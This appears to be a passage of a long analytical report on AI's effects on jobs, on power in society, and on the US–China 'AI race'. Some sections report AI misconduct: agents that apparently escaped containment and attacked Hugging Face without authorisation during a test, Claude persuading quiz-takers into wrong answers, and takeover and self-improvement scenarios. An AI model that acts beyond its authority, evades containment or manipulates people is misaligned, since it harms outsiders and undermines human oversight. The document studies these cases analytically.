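Adjusting for education changes the estimate the most, but it is hard to know what to conclude from that. AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates may remove part of AI's own effect. But if the pandemic damaged students' education, that would also hurt occupations that need graduates, and the adjusted estimate of −9 would be nearer the truth than −18.

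The largest weakness is the sample, which contains too many big firms and too many people in exposed jobs. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the corresponding gap for 2022 to 2024 is about 2 points, compared with 13 points in the ADP records. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Some young people may have found similar work at firms outside the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

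### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think it is premature to blame AI for the decline in early-career hiring. The occupations most exposed to AI are also the easiest to do from home, so looking only at AI will mean attributing the effects of remote work to it. They examine 243 million new hires and 407 million online job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025, and compare changes in hiring across occupations, regions and firms with different levels of AI exposure and remote work. The falling share of early-career workers among new hires is more closely linked to remote and hybrid work than to AI, according to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining*. The likely reason is that new employees learn a lot by sitting next to experienced colleagues,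 so a firm whose experienced staff work from home can offer beginners less training and gains less from hiring them.

The timing also supports this explanation. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Deming, 2026) reports that when ChatGPT came out, juniors' share of new hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries. AI cannot have caused that part of the decline, although it may have caused some of what followed.

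Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the New York Fed found that firms are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm to new workers in occupations exposed to AI.

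Brynjolfsson and colleagues have two good replies. First, the gap they found also appears in jobs that people mostly cannot do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist. Second, when they repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis on the ADP records as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of young people among new hires. The disagreement may come from the data. Lambert and Schindler rely on job adverts and on profiles from a professional networking site, which people update only if they choose to, while payroll records include everyone a firm pays.

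A single lasting drop in hiring would also have made the gap grow for more than three years after ChatGPT's release, so a third reply, that this growth points to a cause that was also growing, as AI was, is weaker than it looks. Most people who were 24 in 2022 already had jobs, but by the middle of 2026 nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 had reached working age after hiring fell. The number of young people in these jobs would therefore have kept shrinking for about four years even if hiring fell once and then stayed flat.

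It is also unclear when any effect of AI began. In a February 2026 follow-up report, the Stanford economists allowed for a start anywhere from 2022 to 2024, according to 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*. If it began in 2024, something else opened the gap. The economist Jed Kolko calls the research so far "collectively inconclusive", which seems right about the cause, but there is much better evidence that firms are hiring fewer young people for this kind of work.

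### The wider labour market

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks how quickly the mix of occupations in the American workforce is changing, because if AI were replacing people on a large scale, some occupations would shrink much faster than others. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the lab's first report, which covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a broadly stable labour market. With data to March 2026, the lab still found no statistically significant fall in employment in the most exposed sectors, according to Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*. Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* reports that people from highly exposed jobs were not taking longer to find work either.

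The Yale results are good evidence against mass displacement, but they are of little use for judging the effect on young workers. The national household survey that such studies use includes too few 23-year-old programmers in any month to measure changes in their employment. A loss of about 1% of jobs, concentrated in one age group, could easily go unnoticed, so the Yale and ADP results can both be right.

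Evidence on recent graduates also points away from a sudden shock. In a September 2026 analysis, Wu found no spike in their unemployment. The main weakness of that measure is that it counts a law graduate who waits tables as employed. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, young people's unemployment has risen slowly over three years, both among those with degrees and among those without. Graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, so they should have fared noticeably worse if AI were the main cause.

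Denmark has better records than the United States for measuring how chatbots affect pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, accounting and law. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours and compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived. They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not. Neither comparison showed a noticeable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 2%.

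The study's main limitation now is that its surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own. The study is also more likely to detect harm to people who have jobs than harm to people who were not hired.

### Why faster work has not meant fewer jobs

The Danish workers reported that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time, or a little over an hour a week. At that rate, a firm could eliminate one job only if it could spread that person's work across some thirty colleagues.

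Larger savings can also shrink on the way to the customer. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases of finished software rose by only 30%. This is Amdahl's law again, since someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and fix what breaks before a release. If writing code made up 36% of the work behind a release and everything else took as long as before, a 180% increase in coding speed would produce exactly a 30% increase in releases:

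1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) = 1.3

With those proportions, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only 56%. The 36% is illustrative rather than measured, and some of the extra code may have been unnecessary. The limit will also move if AI gets better at testing and planning, so the 30% isn't necessarily permanent.

Many American businesses do not yet use AI. The Census Bureau regularly surveys a large sample of them about it. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* reports that only 3.7% used AI in September 2023, when the Bureau first asked, and that recent graduates had already been losing ground to other workers for years. The share using AI reached about 10% in 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, not just in producing goods and services, and the share jumped to about 18%, with much of the increase due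 to the new wording. On the new question, use rose from 18% to 22% over eight months of 2026.

If 22% of firms save 3% of their workers' time, the whole economy saves about 0.7% of working time. This estimate is crude, because big firms use AI more than small ones and agents may save more time than the chatbots of 2024 did, but it helps explain why AI is hard to find in national statistics. American output per hour has grown faster since 2023, at about 2.8% a year, according to figures from the economist Jason Furman cited by Particle.news. Time savings of 0.7% would explain only a small part of that, so either AI is saving much more time than these surveys suggest or most of the improvement has other causes.

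### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

According to Particle.news, American technology companies announced 81,747 layoffs in the first quarter of 2026 and attributed nearly half of them, or roughly 13,000 a month, to AI. Even if AI caused all of the layoffs attributed to it, the monthly number would equal less than 1% of the 1.56 million employed Americans who became unemployed in October 2026.

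There are good reasons to doubt companies' claims that AI caused their layoffs. A chief executive looks more competent saying that AI has made 1,000 people unnecessary than admitting that he hired too many people in 2021. Critics call blaming AI for such layoffs "AI washing". Companies also cut staff because they expect AI to do the work, or to help pay for AI. In both cases they can truthfully cite AI even though it has not taken over anybody's job.

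But companies can also have reasons to keep quiet about AI, since blaming it is unpopular with staff and the public. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026 while investing heavily in AI, and said it wanted less bureaucracy, according to Fortune. Outsiders cannot tell from such a statement whether AI played a part. In February 2026, Jack Dorsey's payments company, Block, laid off about 4,000 people, nearly half its staff. The layoffs set off a brief panic about AI and jobs, according to the America First Policy Institute's *AI and the Labor Market*, but thousands of firms would have to make similar cuts to move the national figures.

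When a company attributes layoffs to AI, what it does afterwards is better evidence than the announcement. If it handles as many customers a year later without refilling the posts, AI may well have replaced the workers. If it advertises the same jobs again or hires contractors to do them, AI probably did not. Counts of announcements also miss vacancies that companies decided not to open, and the ADP records suggest that any effect of AI so far has come through these unopened vacancies.

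### The job market in November 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Unemployment still fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, its lowest level since January 2025, as 178,000 people left the labour force.

The unemployment rate can fall because people give up looking for work, but it does not seem to understate joblessness by much here. If all 178,000 people who left the labour force had stayed and searched without success, the rate would have been about 4.1%. The labour force has shrunk by about 1.04 million in a year, and counting all of those people as unemployed would raise the rate only to 4.6%. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports that the number of people outside the labour force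 who want a job fell by 547,000 in November. That number would be expected to rise if discouraged jobseekers were giving up. Economists attribute the smaller labour force to retirement and tighter immigration.

The loss of 6,000 jobs is also less alarming than it seems. Monthly figures are unreliable. The government first estimated that employers added 60,000 jobs in September, but has since revised that to 3,000. Employers have added an average of 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, far below the 166,000 of 2023 and 2024 but well above the 9,700 of 2025. Because fewer people are looking for work, some economists think unemployment can stay steady with hardly any new jobs. The largest losses in November were in hotels, restaurants and bars, which few people expect AI to affect first. In October, professional and business services, which include a lot of office work exposed to AI, gained jobs, according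 to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

AI is also creating construction jobs. Hindustan Times reports that spending on data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier. Partly because of this boom, construction firms added 95,000 jobs and factories 101,000 in the first ten months of 2026, after both had cut jobs in 2025. National job totals could therefore look healthy even while AI removes office jobs, at least until the construction boom ends.

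### Telling displacement from a weak job market

Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that the unemployment rate cannot isolate the effect of AI because so many other things affect it. Neither a rate of 4% nor a rise to 5% would therefore show whether Amodei's forecast is right. More detailed data would help distinguish the early stages of mass displacement from an ordinary shortage of jobs.

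| What to watch | If AI is displacing people on a large scale | If the job market is weak for other reasons | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which jobs shrink | Exposed jobs, at more and more ages | Many kinds, including those AI can barely do | Only the youngest workers have lost ground in exposed jobs |
| How people lose out | Experienced staff in exposed jobs start losing them | Hiring slows in exposed and unexposed jobs alike | Hiring and departures have both slowed almost everywhere |
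| What firms produce | As much as before, with fewer people | Less, because customers buy less | Output is growing, but so is employment |
| What happens in a recovery | Exposed jobs do not return | Firms hire juniors again | No clear test yet |

The first two rows matter most for the next couple of years. If a one-time drop in hiring explains the gap among young workers, the gap should stop growing by about 2027, though it will spread to people in their late twenties as those who missed out on a first job get older. If AI is the cause and keeps improving, the gap should keep growing, and people in their forties should begin to lose jobs exposed to AI.

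Rising interest rates may provide another test of AI's effect on jobs. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is expected to raise rates in December 2026, and Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics predicts that higher rates and AI will together slow job growth to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027. The two should affect different workers, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that jobs exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates, while construction is very sensitive to them and hardly exposed to AI. Interest rates are therefore the more likely cause if construction workers lose jobs first, and AI is the better explanation if customer service and accounting shrink while construction holds steady. That explanation would still be uncertain, because the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and may understate how much higher rates now hurt office work.

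## Harms to society beyond lost jobs

AI could seriously harm society even if everyone kept their job. A few companies might decide what the government does, or the police might use AI to read everybody's messages. Comparing such harms with each other, or with a rise in unemployment, requires a way to judge how severe a disruption is.

### Four tests of severity

Most of what people mean by "severe" comes down to four questions:

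1. Reach: how many people does the disruption affect?
2. Speed: does it arrive faster than schools, courts, parliaments and other institutions can adapt?
3. Reversibility: can people undo the damage?
4. Correction: do people keep the power to change course?

Whether a harm can be reversed is a different question from whether people can correct what allowed it. A town that loses its archive in a flood cannot get it back, but it can build a flood wall. The subjects of a dictatorship may suffer damage that a new government could repair within a year, but they have no way to install one.

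The table applies the tests to two past disruptions.

| | Industrialisation in Britain, about 1780–1850 | Chinese imports in the United States, about 1999–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Most working people, over two or three generations | 2 to 2.4 million jobs, under 2% of the total, concentrated in certain towns |
| Speed | The number of cotton handloom weavers fell from about 240,000 to 43,000 between 1830 and 1850 | Most of the losses came within about a decade |
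| Reversibility | Wages eventually rose far above their old level, but the weavers' trade never came back | Many towns regained jobs after 2010, mostly for people who had been too young to work when the factories closed |
| Correction | Unions were illegal from 1799 to 1824, and few working men could vote before 1867 | Workers could vote, and both parties turned against free trade with China, but late |

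The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages caught up later in the nineteenth century, but someone who started work in 1780 would probably not have lived to see it. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives a more positive account of the move from farms to factories and offices. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and very few do now. Both accounts are accurate, because a change that turns out well over a century can still be bad for most of the people who live through it.

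Job losses from Chinese imports look trivial if judged only by how many people they affected. A loss of 2.4 million jobs over twelve years is about 17,000 a month, or roughly 1% of the number of employed Americans who became unemployed in October 2026. But the losses were concentrated in particular towns, and the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the share of people with jobs in the worst-hit areas was still depressed in 2019, almost a decade after the surge in imports levelled off. Later work by Autor and his colleagues found that the tariffs the United States put on Chinese goods from 2018 did not raise employment in the industries they protected. If AI did the same kind of damage, it would barely show in national employment figures.

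Unlike American workers, most British workers could not vote. Their only leverage was that factory owners needed their labour and the state needed their taxes and their sons for the army, which gave strikes and riots some force.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could take this kind of influence away without anyone intending it. Most stories of AI catastrophe involve machines that turn against people. In this one, every AI system may do exactly what its owner asks. The argument runs roughly as follows:

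1. States and firms serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers, and need their consent.
2. AI will become able to replace people in most of these roles.
3. Competition will push firms and states to let it.
4. Once firms and states need people less, they have less reason to serve them.
5. The economy, the state and culture will fail to keep one another in check, because the same pressures act on all three.
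6. People could therefore lose their influence for good.

Some historical evidence supports the claim that rulers treat people better when they need them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced responsive government partly to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. They also point to rentier states, which live off oil or similar income instead of taxes and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite while ignoring everyone else. However, being needed may matter more for winning rights than for keeping them. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and remains one, and a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over long periods, found that oil did not generally make them less democratic.

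The claim that AI can replace people in all these roles is a forecast, and there is little sign of it happening so far. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American output at around 60% for over a century, and income and payroll taxes still bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue. The argument holds completely only if AI and robots do nearly everything people do, including policing and soldiering. But governments' dependence on people could shrink gradually, without a sudden leap in AI's abilities. A government that received half of its revenue from AI companies would still depend on other sources for the rest.

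Competition is the argument's main explanation for why people would go along with this. A firm that insists on having a person check every decision may lose business to a faster rival, and a government that refuses to automate its army may fear one that does. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, with little resistance from the people in them. But people act on what they expect, which is why a healthy bank can fail if enough customers believe it is about to. People who expect AI to make them powerless might strike, riot or vote to ban it long before it could. Jedlička calls such a rupture, caused by the anticipation of advanced AI, a "social singularity".

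He is right that a smooth slide is unlikely, but resistance can fail. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise. They expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of the money on influencing politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Governments did eventually tax and restrict smoking, but only after it had killed millions of people.

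### Whether voters and courts keep their power

The most serious objection is that people have power that does not depend on being useful. American pensioners do little paid work, yet pensions and healthcare for the elderly take up roughly a third of the federal budget, largely because pensioners vote. Courts also rule against governments, despite having no army to enforce their rulings.

One reply is that pensioners live in a country that still needs workers, and those workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has seen what happens to voting rights in a state that needs hardly any of its citizens. A second reply is that election results and court rulings have effect because officials, police officers and soldiers go along with them, and can refuse orders from a leader who defies the result or ruling. A leader with an automated police force has less need to worry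 about refusals. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome in which elections continue but matter less. Politicians would rely on AI to work out which laws to pass and what existing law means, and the law would grow too complicated for people to challenge without AI's help.

The objection does show that people's influence need not fall with their economic value. Voters lose power only if someone takes it or they give it away, and a country with working elections can pass laws beforehand to prevent this, for example by reserving certain posts in the police, the army and the courts for people. The objection applies much less to autocracies, where people have little influence beyond what comes from being needed.

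Amodei also believes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population, and he worries that the very rich already have too much influence. At its height, John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American output. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Americans responded to the power of Rockefeller's generation by breaking up his company, Standard Oil, in 1911 and amending the constitution in 1913 to allow a federal income tax. By Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, Americans could do this partly because industrialists needed their labor.

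### Whether the damage could spread and last

The usual proposal for supporting people who lose their jobs to AI is to tax AI and pay them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then have no economic leverage over the state, which could threaten to stop the payments. This risk is real, but it doesn't necessarily rule out the policy. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982, and politicians there have found it politically dangerous to cut the payment because residents can vote them out. The comparison is limited, though, because Alaska is part of a much larger country that depends on its citizens.

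AI could also harm society by changing which ideas spread. A harmful ideology has always needed living followers, so one that destroyed its followers tended to die out. If AI systems write, spread and respond to most of what people read, an idea could thrive without benefiting the people who read it. An early and fairly harmless example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and even models from other companies can now slip into imitating it. How much this matters depends on how much of culture people hand over to AI, which nobody can estimate well.

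It is also hard to know whether the loss would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues say no one has a plausible, concrete plan for stopping it, but that people can still intervene. They suggest measuring how much of the economy AI controls, requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue and making democratic processes faster and more representative. Most limits on AI would cost money, so firms would look for ways around them, and a country that adopted them alone might fall behind. The slow pace ought to give institutions time to adapt, but it might also mean the problem never seems urgent in any particular year.

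### Amodei against Narayanan and Kapoor

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Amodei asks what would happen if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appeared in about 2027. Its population would be millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a country might attack people of its own accord, help terrorists, help a dictator or a company seize power, disrupt the economy, or change life so quickly that it causes other problems. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

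Some of these harms need no violence. For example, Amodei thinks the American government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. In the past, nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and identify disloyal citizens. He also imagines people who let an AI tell them what to do and say all day, and live well but without freedom or pride in what they achieve. He does not claim that any of this is likely, and he rejects the argument that AI will inevitably seek power.

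Narayanan and Kapoor think the basic mistake is treating AI as a country of geniuses. They regard it as a tool that people can and should control. The opening of their original essay, quoted on the blog ayjay, presents "AI is normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Electricity and the internet also count as normal, so a normal technology can transform society.

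Their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology stresses that a technology's social effects are hard to foresee. Most observers were surprised when chatbots seemed to encourage delusions in some users, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had predicted did not happen. They therefore put resilience ahead of forecasting and of trying to prevent every harm. Harms that are already happening can still be regulated. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss recent work, points out that their case against drastic policies does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or AI's effects on the environment.

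### How fast AI spreads

The main disagreement is about how quickly a new ability changes how people live and work. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation for the World Bank, divides the process into four stages and gives an example of each:

1. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model.
2. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor that uses AI.
3. Early adopters change what they do, and people start making simple apps for themselves.
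4. Organisations and society adapt, perhaps until software is tailored to each person.

AI can greatly speed up the first stage without helping much with the last. Narayanan and Kapoor note that American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. They also distinguish between having access to AI and using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024.

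Some of this evidence is out of date. The guide plays down ChatGPT's early growth to 100 million users in two months by noting that it had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. ChatGPT now has more than six times that many users, so the slowdown was temporary. This does not refute the argument, which is about how people use the product. The finding that AI raised programmers' coding activity far more than their software releases supports Narayanan and Kapoor better, because it suggests that the later stages do hold AI back.

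Amodei accepts that some industries will take years to adopt AI, but argues that "diffusion effects merely buy us time", and perhaps not much, because start-ups can help old companies adopt AI or put them out of business. This argument is strong for software and advertising, where a start-up can simply open for business, but weak for hospitals, courts and air traffic control, where a newcomer needs permission.

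Even if AI spreads slowly, it may not be a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, criticizes them for jumping from the claim that AI's impacts arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies. Impacts might be gradual only at first. The criticism is fair, and gradual disempowerment would be a slow change unlike anything before it. But a slow start still matters for the speed test, whatever one calls the technology, because it gives institutions longer to prepare.

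### What intelligence alone can achieve

Amodei and his critics also disagree about how much power intelligence brings. Amodei thinks a country of AI geniuses would have a good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. It would have no bodies, but it could control robots and pay or persuade people to act for it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that extra intelligence would bring this much power. People use tools, including AI, so the relevant comparison is between an AI and a trained team with good software. Many limits on AI, such as laws, liability and the time experiments take, are also external, and a better-designed AI would still face them.

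To make this testable, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In a 2025 experiment, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while either a person or Claude tried to talk them into a right or a wrong answer. Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders in both directions, and the people it misled earned less. The human persuaders had a financial incentive but were not trained professionals, so the experiment does not quite test the prediction. The result still counts against it, and it matters for the correction test because voters who are easy to mislead have less real control over policy.

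AI self-improvement could change the answer to both questions. In January Amodei thought AI might be one or two years from building its successor on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the outside limits to hold even then, but they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this. In an August 2026 essay based on two case studies, they concluded that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are a small sample, and the conclusion may not hold for long, but studies like this are a better guide to severity than user numbers or forecasts.

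### The agents' attack on Hugging Face

In his January essay, Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" and said that much stronger government action would need better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. The agents' unauthorised attack on Hugging Face in July provided some of that evidence, and by September he had changed his mind about the pace of AI development.

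The attack was a minor disruption by any of the four tests. It matters as evidence that AI systems can harm outsiders even when nobody misuses them, which a sceptic could previously have denied. Amodei is extrapolating from the attack when he fears a much more destructive swarm, which would require the agents to become far more capable while their developers fail to fix the faults.

Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's outlook can read the attack as a serious but familiar security failure that calls for better containment and more resilient targets. They would expect the damage to be small, as it was, because the world has many defences outside the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so does not seem particularly hard. The attack makes that look optimistic, because OpenAI had strong reasons to contain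 its agents and failed to. It also fits poorly with their claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI and not while they develop it. The agents were carrying out a test, and the company they attacked had no say in whether the test took place.

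## Whether AI development is an arms race

The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the standard definition of an arms race in 1958: a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or alliances, caused by conflicting aims or by fear of each other. Under this definition, each side must keep adding weapons in response to the other's, so two countries that both rearm because of a third are not in an arms race with each other.

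The battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War fits the definition well. In 1909 the British government planned to order four battleships. The navy wanted six because it feared that Germany was secretly building faster, and after a public outcry the government settled on eight.

Some arms races are about having more weapons and others about having better ones. Huntington thought that races for better weapons were less likely to end in war, because each invention makes older weapons obsolete and gives the side that is behind a chance to catch up. For example, Britain had a large lead in older battleships, but its launch of HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906 made those ships obsolete and gave its rivals a chance to catch up. An AI arms race would mostly be about better systems.

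### Richardson's equations

Between the world wars Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist, worked out how two states could drive each other to arm. Let *x* be the weapons one state has and *y* those of its rival:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here dx/dt is how fast the first state's stock of weapons grows. Three things affect it:

- *ky* is fear. The more weapons the rival has, the faster the state arms, and *k* measures how strongly it reacts.
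- *ax* is the burden. Weapons cost money and taxpayers tire of paying, so a large stock slows further growth.
- *g* is whatever makes the state arm regardless of its rival's weapons. Richardson had grievances and ambitions in mind.

The rival's equation works the same way, with *l* for fear, *b* for the burden and *h* for grievances.

Suppose Germany adds weapons worth 100. Britain responds by adding 100 × k/a, the point at which the burden of its extra weapons balances its extra fear. Germany reacts by adding another 100 × kl/ab. If kl is smaller than ab, each addition is smaller than the last and the build-up levels off. For example, if a and b are 0.2 and k and l are 0.1, the additions are 100, 50, 25 and so on. If kl exceeds ab, the additions keep growing. Raising k and l to 0.3 makes them 100, 150, 225 and so on. In practice, such a race stops when someone runs out of money, the two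 sides make a deal, or they fight.

Richardson found that his equations closely fitted the military spending of Europe's two alliances before 1914, but he had only a handful of data points. The equations are more useful for showing what to look for. For AI, the hope of profit belongs in *g* and *h*, because it makes companies build whether or not a foreign rival exists. If *k* and *l* were zero, both countries could still build AI very quickly without being in an arms race.

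### Other kinds of contest

| | Who competes | What they want | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | States | More military power than a rival | War, agreement or exhaustion |
| Commercial competition | Companies | Customers and profit | Usually never |
| Race to invent something | Anyone | To be first | When somebody succeeds |

A security dilemma can cause an arms race. Two states that want only to be safe may still arm against each other, because neither can be sure what the other's weapons are for. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive and defensive weapons look alike. AI often makes the two hard to tell apart, since a program that finds holes in software so that the owner can fix them can also find them for an attacker. An arms race can also happen without a security dilemma,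 if one state does mean to conquer the other and its rival arms out of justified fear.

AI development would be an arms race in the full sense politicians usually intend if it met five conditions: the rivals are states, the object is military, each side builds up in response to the other, one side's gain is the other's loss, and there is a finish line. Huntington's definition does not require a finish line, and the battleship race had none, but the list includes one because people who talk about an AI arms race also tend to talk about winning it.

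### States or companies

Members of Congress usually describe the race as one between countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a paper on how race framing affects regulation, quotes a House Republican saying that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". The American and Chinese governments also act like rivals. Zhang (2026) reports that shortly before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in May 2026, China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and the United States tightened its rules on electronics-testing laboratories in China.

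But companies do most of the work of building AI. Private investors put $67.2 billion into American AI in 2023, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024). The Pentagon's AI budget request for 2024 was about $1.8 billion, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. American companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

Chinese AI is also commercial. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, points out that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is competing for users in China with its chatbot Doubao, while the developer MiniMax earns roughly 70% of its revenue from customers abroad.

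Private shipyards built many of the battleships too, but they built them to fill navy orders, whereas no government ordered ChatGPT. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races going on at once, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. That seems right, but the race between companies probably explains more of the spending, since OpenAI would still have to worry about Anthropic and Google if China gave up AI.

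### Whether the object is military

Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military technology, argued in a 2019 essay, *The Frame Problem*, that AI is a broad set of techniques with mostly civilian uses, not a weapon. China's main economic planning agency has likewise compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Roff also feared that calling the competition an arms race could make conflict more likely.

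However, rivals can arm themselves with a technology that is not a weapon. Before 1914, German generals worried that Russia's new railways would let it bring its army to the border faster. The American and Chinese militaries both plainly want AI. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to build it into many systems, arguing that military AI will be a race and "speed wins", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon.

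Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was ordinary modernisation rather than an arms race. In an arms race, military spending grows unusually fast because of a rival, but he found that AI accounted for less than 1% of American military spending. He still worried that competition could push armies into using unsafe systems.

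The later figures partly support him. The Pentagon's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, about 31% a year. That is fast enough for an arms race, but the 2024 request was only about 0.2% of the military budget. The 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. That figure isn't comparable to the earlier ones because it covers a lot of drones, but even so it was under 2% of the total.

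A small budget share is weaker evidence against an arms race in AI than against one in ships. A navy has to pay for its whole fleet, but an army can rent a model that a company spent billions developing for office workers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a company whose main product is a chatbot. Military budgets therefore understate how much military power a country gets from AI.

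### Whether each side is responding to the other

The fight over chips is the best evidence of a response. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, partly to slow Chinese AI. China has since tried to become self-sufficient. Zhang describes the release of V4 by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, in April 2026 as part of a push to build everything at home, from models and software to chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the pattern a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures make China look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

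Export controls do not fit neatly into Richardson's equations, because a state uses them to weaken its rival rather than to strengthen itself. They have opposite effects on China's equation. They raise *b*, the burden, by making AI more expensive to build, and they raise *h* by giving China a grievance and a reason not to depend on American suppliers.

Disagreements about the controls are often about which effect is larger. In a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, who defends the controls, quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that bans on advanced chips were. Phenomenal World (2025) says the controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Both could be right, since a chip shortage can hold a company back and also lead it to do more with the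 chips it has.

The United States has also loosened the controls repeatedly. It now allows Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. This approach could keep China dependent on the United States, but a company that wanted to sell more chips would also have reason to make the same argument.

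The two states are clearly responding to each other over chips. There is much less evidence that they build AI models mainly because of each other, and no good estimate of whether kl exceeds ab.

### Whether one side's gain is the other's loss

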